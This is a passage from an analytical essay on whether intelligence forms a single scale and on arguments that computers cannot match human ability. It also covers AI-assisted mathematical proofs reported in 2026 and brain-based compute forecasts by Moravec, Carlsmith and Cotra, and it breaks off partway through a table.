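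C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The S-shaped function σ converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and converts 0 into 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated C at 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, the equation would predict scores of about 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

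The equation makes the strong assumption that a model with a higher C than another should do better on every benchmark. If it fit perfectly, overtaking on the scale would be the same as dominance. But C can't rank the person and the original machine in the example above, because each is better than the other at something. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability isn't one number. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

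Still, one number summarises the models' scores surprisingly well. Krakauer found that the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, far more than g does in people. Some of this reflects progress, since newer models tend to be better at everything, but the figure was still 77% after he removed that trend. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It treats the result partly as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

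Other analyses find more than one dimension. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variation to one factor but finds up to three factors that are stronger than chance would produce. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested the creativity of 83 models and found a common factor that remained strong after controlling for general reasoning ability. If this is right, a model's reasoning scores don't fully predict how creative it is.

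Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. But the first group contained only eight models and the second only four, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

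It is also unclear why models have a general factor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers two explanations in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so developers who improve it improve them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second component of the scores, which it named "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at carrying out long tasks with software but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic has concentrated on.

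In a deep world, progress in mathematics gives forecasters a reason to expect progress in law or medicine, whereas in a contingent world it gives them a reason to expect progress only in fields where developers put in similar work.

None of these scales includes people. Ho and colleagues, for example, ranked models only against other models. A single scale would probably fit the results less well if people were added, because a typical person fails nearly every advanced mathematics problem but can operate unfamiliar software and spot the mug with no steam.

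Even if intelligence is a single scale, we might know from C which model is ahead without knowing by how much. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares C with IQ. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. Similarly, a higher C is good evidence that a model is better, but the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of σ, and other curves can fit the data just as well.

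### A space of many minds

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, rejects the single scale in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He compares it to the old idea of a ladder of evolution with humans at the top, which biologists have given up because every living species has been evolving for the same length of time. He thinks there is no ladder of intelligence either, and points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly pictures intelligence as a space with many dimensions, one for each kind of thinking, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

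This is a good argument against a single scale, and the AI data don't refute it, because they cover only systems that companies built in similar ways for similar customers. But Kelly also predicts that machines will beat people at many kinds of thinking, while no single machine will ever be better than people at everything they do. The lack of a single scale doesn't support his denial of dominance.

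Kelly bases this prediction on the claim that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose machine can't outperform specialised ones. Even if that is true, it means only that a general machine will lose to specialised machines. A family car is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but it beats a horse and cart at both. To show that people will always keep some advantage, Kelly would need evidence that people are close to the limit of what is possible at some task.

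Many forecasts don't require a single entity that outperforms people at everything. Kelly notes that no one machine can outdo an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class can. An employer could still replace a worker by buying several machines.

Braga and Logan reach a similar conclusion from the claim that human and machine intelligence are "of a completely different nature". In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, they liken ranking the two to comparing apples and oranges. But people can compare apples and oranges by weight, price or sugar content, though there may be no answer to which is better overall. Braga and Logan make a specific comparison of this sort when they say that computers outperform people at logic and computation. They also say that machine intelligence can never exceed human intelligence, which is the kind of overall ranking their analogy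 rules out.

The uneven abilities of current systems are better evidence for the critics. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that few people could even begin, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one test may be harder. Relative to people, though, the model's abilities are clearly uneven, and *Humanity's First Exam* shows the same unevenness in models' mistakes on easy visual questions. Current models resemble the original machine in the example more than the improved one. But the weak scores are also rising, and a system with uneven abilities could still pass the human level in its weakest one.

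### How wide is the human range?

An older dispute is about how long machines will take to go from the level of the least able people to that of the most able. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, because human brains are so alike. He thinks forecasters mistakenly picture the two gaps as about equal. If he is right, a machine that took decades to reach the level of a chimpanzee might go from the level of an ordinary person to that of Einstein almost overnight.

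Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replied that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply that AI will move quickly from the lowest human ability to the highest. She imagined a yard full of rocket cars, some of which can barely move because of a broken part. A mechanic might repair one in an afternoon, but an inventor whose first home-made car has just reached two miles an hour is still far from building a rocket car. Similarly, harmful mutations could make some people much less able than others even if designing a better brain is hard.

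Scott Alexander weighed the two views in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He had once found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, partly because Go programs went from never beating a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol within about six months. But Grace had found that chess programs took around fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

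One of Alexander's explanations was that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its overall results happen to fall within the human range. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any driver but may handle ice badly. He found it surprising that the average lands in the human range so often. A reader suggested that this is because people hold contests only where both sides have a chance.

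Alexander also tried to measure the gaps with the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The chimpanzee figure is five times the mouse figure, and the human figure is three times the chimpanzee figure, so the first gap is larger as a ratio. But the second is larger as a difference, at 5 points against 2. There is therefore no definite answer to how wide the human range is until someone justifies a particular scale. Measuring how many years chess programs took to get from beginner to champion doesn't require such a scale, only a way to rank chess players.

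### What Tegmark assumed

Ogilvy directed his racetrack criticism at *Life 3.0*. In that book, Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals" and human-level AGI as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans. The AGI definition compares AI with humans task by task and requires no overall score.

Tegmark also rejects measuring intelligence with a single number such as an IQ. Because there are many possible goals, he argues, it makes no sense to ask whether a program that plays only chess is more intelligent than one that plays only Go. A third program is more intelligent than both if it is at least as good as they are at everything and better at something. This definition leaves some programs unranked, so it does not require the single scale that Ogilvy accused Tegmark's book of assuming.

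Ogilvy's criticism would apply better to one of the book's illustrations, a landscape Tegmark borrows from Hans Moravec. The height of the ground represents how hard a task is for computers, and the rising water represents what they can do. A single water level suggests that machines master tasks in a fixed order as one general ability increases. But even in this picture, the water covers one task at a time, and Tegmark's definition of AGI doesn't depend on the order.

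Forecasts differ in how much they depend on intelligence being a single scale. The prediction that machines will do every cognitive task at least as well as people requires only a list of tasks and a way to judge each one. The prediction that machines will take over most paid work also requires weighting the tasks, which can be done using wages and hours. The claim that an AI will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person requires an intelligence scale with a true zero and equal units, which nobody has developed.

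Good's intelligence explosion depends less on intelligence being a single scale than its name suggests. For it to start, machines would have to surpass people at designing better machines, but they could still be worse than people at everything else. How far the explosion then went would depend on how much each improvement helped with the next.

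## Arguments that computers cannot reach human ability

A forecast that compares machines with people task by task doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but it fails if computers can never do some of the tasks. Several writers have argued that they can't, because computers work differently from people. This is a stronger claim than Searle's, since his Chinese room answers questions as well as a native speaker.

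### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The oldest of these arguments comes from logic. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". A computer can check such a list without using the statements' meaning. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of this kind. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

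In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic. He gave every statement and every proof a number, so that a statement about numbers could also be about proofs. For any such system F, he constructed a statement G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F did prove G, the proof could be checked within F, so F could also prove that a proof of G exists. That amounts to proving that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

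The Oxford philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961):

1. A computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the computer can't prove F's statement G.
3. A person can see that G is true.

Conclusion: no person is equivalent to such a computer.

Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical insight is not computable, and suggested that it comes from undiscovered physics in tiny protein tubes inside neurons. He did not rule out that engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics, but if he is right, that device would not be an ordinary computer.

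Whether the argument works depends on step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas had published. Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas needs the same confidence about a system that captures all of his own mathematical reasoning. Nobody has seen such a system, and it would be enormously complicated.

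Experts have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler formal systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system that Gottlob Frege had spent years building as a foundation for arithmetic. Alonzo Church published a system of logic in 1932, and two of his students showed in 1935 that it was inconsistent.

Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that only the beliefs they accept beyond doubt after reflection count. Those beliefs may be consistent, but Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people were machines, they would be unable to prove theirs, and they do seem unable to. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the more cautious conclusion that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no person can ever solve. Turing had pointed out in 1947 that theorems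 like these limit only machines that never make mistakes.

Penrose gives Goodstein's theorem as one example of insight. The theorem is about sequences that start with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written that way too. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the second changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that the standard axioms of arithmetic are too weak to prove this.

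People can see that the theorem is true by reasoning about infinite numbers. But a computer can do the same if a programmer gives it axioms for infinite sets, and computers have checked proofs of this kind. The limit comes from one set of axioms and does not apply to computers in general.

Lucas's argument yields no prediction about any problem that mathematicians work on. Many readers took a looser claim from Penrose that can be checked, which is that computers won't make deep mathematical discoveries because discovery needs insight.

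### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* had gone looking for the best book-length case against imminent, world-ending AI, and settled on the first edition. The core argument is the same in both editions, and Landgrebe and Smith (2022) set it out in the foreword to the first. In slightly shortened form:

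1. An AGI must be at least about as intelligent as people are.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Conclusion: AGI is impossible.

A complex system, in this sense, has parts whose interactions keep changing, draws energy from outside and behaves differently in different surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they deny that anyone can use those laws to predict what it will do. One of their examples is turbulence, which mathematicians have failed to solve for generations.

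A critic could dispute step 3, since a climate simulation can produce realistic hurricanes without predicting any particular one. But the argument depends mostly on step 2, and a machine has to model the brain only if nothing else can do what the brain does. Engineers can't predict every eddy in the air around a wing, but they still build aeroplanes that outfly birds. Similarly, the developers of a language model need examples and a loss to minimise, but not a theory of the brain, and evolution produced brains without any model.

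Landgrebe and Smith know about alternatives to emulation and reject them. They can argue that text is also the product of a complex system, and so predict that a network fitted to past conversations will fail when people say something new. In a chapter on why machines will not master human language, they use a heading that calls conversation machines "doomed to fail". The first edition of their book appeared in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

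The evidence so far goes against this prediction. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at once. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Five minutes is short, and passing for human isn't the same as mastering a language, but a system that could only replay old patterns should have failed quickly.

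Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weak, because conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion by any method, while steps 3 to 5 of their argument rule out only emulation. There are also billions of physical systems with human-level intelligence, but no known perpetual motion machines.

They also predict that no machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of a crow. This is hard to test because someone has to decide which tasks count. A crow can't prove a theorem or translate a letter, and no robot can feed itself in an unfamiliar wood. The prediction assumes a ranking of minds, much like the one that critics of the racetrack metaphor object to.

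### New uses for old things

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue from biology in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Their central term is "affordance", the psychologist James Gibson's word for what a thing offers to a creature that can use it. A screwdriver drives screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or, tied to a pole, spear a fish. Its uses depend on what else is around and what someone wants, so nobody can list them all or deduce the next use from known ones.

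Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that no algorithm can have general intelligence. They hold that general intelligence requires finding new uses for things, and that an algorithm can work only within the possibilities its programmers defined in advance.

The doubtful step is the one about algorithms. A fixed set of building blocks doesn't imply a fixed list of things to build, as the 26 letters of the alphabet show. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies of just 20 tokens. Its programmers defined that space in advance by fixing the vocabulary, but nobody has listed the replies that describe a use for a screwdriver.

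Psychologists test this ability by asking people for unusual uses of common objects. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave the test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, though the best human answers were as good or better. The result counts against the claim that algorithms can't propose new uses. It is weaker evidence that they can find uses that work in practice, because the test doesn't require the suggestions to work. Yufei Tian and colleagues found soon afterwards that language models given practical problems to solve with household objects often proposed physically impossible steps.

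Jaeger and four colleagues point out in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024) that before anyone can solve a problem, someone has to decide what the problem is and which of countless facts matter to it. Algorithms need a well-defined problem to start from. If a second algorithm defines that problem, something has to define the second algorithm's problem, and so on without end. Jaeger and his colleagues believe organisms escape this regress because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things matter to them.

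Training may be a way out of the regress. A trained network weighs some parts of its input more heavily than others because doing so reduced its loss in the past, without a rule listing what is relevant. Evolution did something similar for animals. Jaeger and his colleagues could answer that people chose the loss and the data, which is true of every current model. If they are right, machines will keep depending on people to decide which problems are worth working on and to notice when a problem has changed.

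### A proof that learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and five colleagues accept that human thought may be computation, but argue that engineers can't produce human-like thought by training a machine on data, because the training would take too long.

Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer with perfect data, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She wants a program, within a set length, that behaves like a person in new situations slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and her colleagues proved that no learning method can find such a program efficiently in general. They assume, as most computer scientists believe, that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve a large family of hard puzzles called NP-complete problems.

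The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the engineer had a fast method. Someone could give it examples from an unknown source and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a short program could at least partly predict the source. If it didn't, no short program could distinguish the source from a random one. The fast method could therefore tell these two kinds of source apart, which computer scientists have shown to be as hard as solving the puzzles.

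Better chips would not fix a running time that is "too long" in this sense. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second takes about a second for n = 60 and about 42 billion years for n = 120.

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, objecting to what the proof assumes about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for *every* possible source of examples, including artificial ones that encode very hard puzzles. Human behaviour is a single, highly structured source, and the proof doesn't show that it is one of the hard ones. Guerzhoy thought a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly. It would also need to account for how a particular learning system favours some patterns over others, and may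 favour those in human behaviour.

How hard a problem is in general is often a poor guide to how hard it is in the cases people care about. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is hard in general, but in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip-design problem. Van Rooij and her colleagues could fairly answer that nobody has shown human behaviour to be an easy case either.

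Centaur's success in predicting people's choices suggests that parts of human behaviour are easy enough to learn. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns how the difficulty grows with size and sets no limit at any particular size. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show that a given machine is impossible. An AI also doesn't have to behave like a person to do people's work.

### The mathematics of 2026

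Mathematics is a good place to test these arguments, because Lucas and Penrose chose it and a proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether a person or a computer found it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model had not mainly been searching for exceptions. The release included complete proofs for 42% of the 372 in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

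The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, followed on 20 November. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line, which would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The usual estimate is about 38,000 too high, and the hypothesis guarantees an error of no more than about 1.1 million.

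Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by the next day a team at the University of Waterloo had compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and successfully checked the proof with a second, independently written checker.

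Gary Marcus, who had earlier defended the view that the brain is a computer, warned against reading too much into the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argued that the AI could not have done it alone, since an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he steered the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Marcus's point applies much less to the October results. Most of those came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

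djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls this unprecedented in the history of science. The closest analogue may be what professional Go players went through after the program AlphaGo, djbinder suggests, but they could go on competing with one another, whereas a theorem stays proved once anyone has proved it. The mathematician Kit Yates expects people to remember the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI "had overtaken humans" in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work, as he writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

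### Solving and understanding

Many mathematicians were unhappy well before the Riemann proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September, Tao (2026) shared a declaration that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners had signed. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but objected that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of understanding.

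The medallists explained that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. If companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, the sign loses its value. In Ogilvy's terms, the medallists think people have mistaken solving problems, which is a means of mathematics, for its end.

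The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis illustrates the worry. Alpöge published no readable account, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says a written version is 60,000 pages long. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them understanding, so in their view the AI results don't qualify. Anyone may use the word that way, but the Riemann hypothesis is true under either definition. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to work only if the general version of the hypothesis held. That certainty now exists, whether or not anyone understands why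 the test works.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that what counts as understanding has changed before. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, which he treats as a reason to keep human understanding central. He adds that this reason doesn't apply to anyone happy to let AI do the understanding and applying too.

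Machines may also help explain proofs. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof in about 76,000 lines. It is still code, but less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems.

### What the proofs count against

The results refute the looser claim that people took from Penrose, that deep discovery in mathematics requires something a computer can't do. Programs running on ordinary chips found proofs that the best mathematicians had failed to find. The programs may have had no insight, as a defender could say, but then the discoveries didn't require it, and the defender's claim is about understanding rather than ability.

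The proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Lean's axioms does not refute Lucas's formal argument, because the hypothesis was never one of the truths that, by Gödel's theorem, such a system cannot prove. No list of solved problems could refute Lucas, so his argument is of little use to forecasters.

Claude does mathematics without emulating a human nervous system, so step 2 of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is false for mathematics. This weakens their case, because their book includes theoretical thinking in its chapter on why there will be no machine intelligence. They can still maintain step 2 for general intelligence, because negotiation and friendship have no equivalent of the proof assistant, which lets a system check at once whether its mathematics is correct.

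Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's argument that algorithms can't find new uses for old tools also loses some force. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding his favourite technique, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". The argument is more plausible for physical objects, where no computer can check a plan line by line.

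The results don't bear directly on van Rooij's theorem, because it is about human-like behaviour and nobody asked these systems to produce that, but they do support Guerzhoy's reply. Deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is itself one of the puzzles that are hard in general. Gödel raised a version of this question in a 1956 letter to von Neumann, asking how quickly a machine could find such proofs. The model failed on about nine in ten of the problems that OpenAI gave it, but it solved hundreds of the others despite the general difficulty.

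The argument about relevance is the hardest to judge. A mathematician whom Torres cites says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, and picking the useful parts out of so much material means searching for what is relevant. But OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and Alpöge chose to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had already stated these questions precisely, in some cases more than a century ago, so Jaeger and his colleagues can argue that people had done the part they say algorithms can't do. To test that, researchers would have to give a machine no problem and see whether mathematicians found the questions it came up with worth answering.

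## Forecasts that use the brain as a yardstick

Some forecasts measure the brain and the computer in the same units. The forecaster estimates how much computation the brain's work amounts to, then extends the trend in computing power to predict when computers will match it. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of steps per second. If Ogilvy's complaint about the racetrack applies to any forecasts, it should apply to these.

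### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec made the classic forecast of this kind in *Mind Children*, starting from the retina. He had learned from his work on robot vision that a program needs about 100 steps to detect an edge or a movement in one small patch of an image. The retina covers roughly a million patches about ten times a second, so he put its work at 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or 10⁹, calculations per second. He multiplied this by about 10,000 to account for the rest of the brain, which gave 10¹³. Supercomputers looked likely to reach that speed by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI around then.

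The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach this figure in 2023.

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 2,000 times Moravec's, but computing power has grown exponentially, so even a gap this large has a limited effect on the forecast. A factor of 2,000 is about eleven doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, the larger estimate makes the predicted date about 22 years later.

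Moravec was right about the hardware. By 2010 the fastest supercomputers could do more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, a hundred times what he thought was necessary, but nobody knew how to make them think like a person. Kurzweil was too optimistic even about hardware. A graphics card that cost about $1,000 in 2023 was several hundred times slower than he predicted, though the gap is smaller for the low-precision arithmetic that AI often uses.

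Both men knew that a fast computer also needs software, and Moravec expected engineers to develop it once they had the hardware. He had little reason to allow for the computing power needed for training. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* points out that in 1988 researchers could train networks only a few layers deep, and that programmers wrote most AI systems by hand. Moravec's figure of 10¹³ leaves out the computation done by evolution and during childhood, both of which an adult brain benefits from.

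### How much computation is enough?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the most careful estimate of the brain's computing power. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do every cognitive task that a brain can do, which is a question about ends. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour.

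His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), explains the question with a bridge. Someone wants to build a brick bridge but can only study a steel one. They could work out how many bricks would do the steel's job and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough. A better design might need fewer. But there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to. Carlsmith thinks "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" has the same problem. He sorts its possible meanings into four groups and finds difficulties with all of them. So he partly agrees with critics of the racetrack, but their point doesn't affect the question of how much computation is enough.

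For the same reason, Carlsmith says his estimates don't assume that the brain performs "operations analogous to FLOPs" or otherwise resembles a computer. A weather simulation needs a certain number of arithmetic steps even though a storm does no arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions familiar differences between brains and computers, such as noise and having a body, but none of them by itself makes his estimates wrong. A critic would have to show that reproducing the brain's abilities takes more arithmetic than he allows, or that no amount of arithmetic would be enough, contrary to his assumption.

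He used four methods. The one he trusts most adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the signals between cells:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The upper figure is enough to run a simple version of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. With 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He guesses that learning, glia and the chemicals that spread between cells add comparatively little, because most of these processes are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. For example, a hormone level that changes over minutes needs far less frequent updates than a voltage that changes in milliseconds.

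This guess could be wrong, especially about learning. The amount of computation allowed for each neuron could also be too small. If every neuron needed an artificial network like the one David Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a single cortical cell, the whole brain might need about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith objects to the second method, Moravec's, because the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates motion, for example, and adapts to different levels of light. Artificial networks that more fully predict the retina's output suggest a figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone. The brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and the figure from the networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

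Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the visual cortex. A network that sorts photographs into categories uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. Using figures he calls "very made-up", he assumed that doing this as well as a person would take 100 times as much computation, and that the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity. On those assumptions, the whole brain would come to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

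The third method looks for an upper limit in physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer limited to the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Each ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, so the computer could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit isn't strict, because the brain doesn't have to work by ordinary FLOPs, and in theory a computation can erase very few bits. But several of the experts were confident that doing what the brain does would take far fewer FLOP/s than this.

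The last method compares how quickly brains and supercomputers move information. It gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith says he has not checked these estimates.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a plausible range, that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is under 10%. His four methods all depend on the same limited knowledge of the brain, so they aren't fully independent. The range is still useful for ruling out some claims. In 2020 a single chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the billion-dollar Fugaku supercomputer could do about 4 × 10¹⁷. If he is roughly right, computers fast enough to run a human-level AI existed by 2020.

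That is why he gave no date. Somebody still had to create the software, and training a network takes far more computation than running it. One of his examples is an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one whose effect on the world would be comparable to the industrial revolution's. She explained in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that such a system need not be a full AGI. She used the date when training one would become affordable as a proxy for its arrival date. As Epoch AI explains in its guide to the report, this approach treats computation as a key bottleneck.

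Cotra's biological anchors are quantities from biology that might indicate how much training is necessary. She gave each of six hypotheses a probability. The amounts below are her median estimates for 2020 algorithms.

| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Training computation (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain's computing speed | 10³¹ | 20% |
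| Genome | The brain's speed and the size of the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
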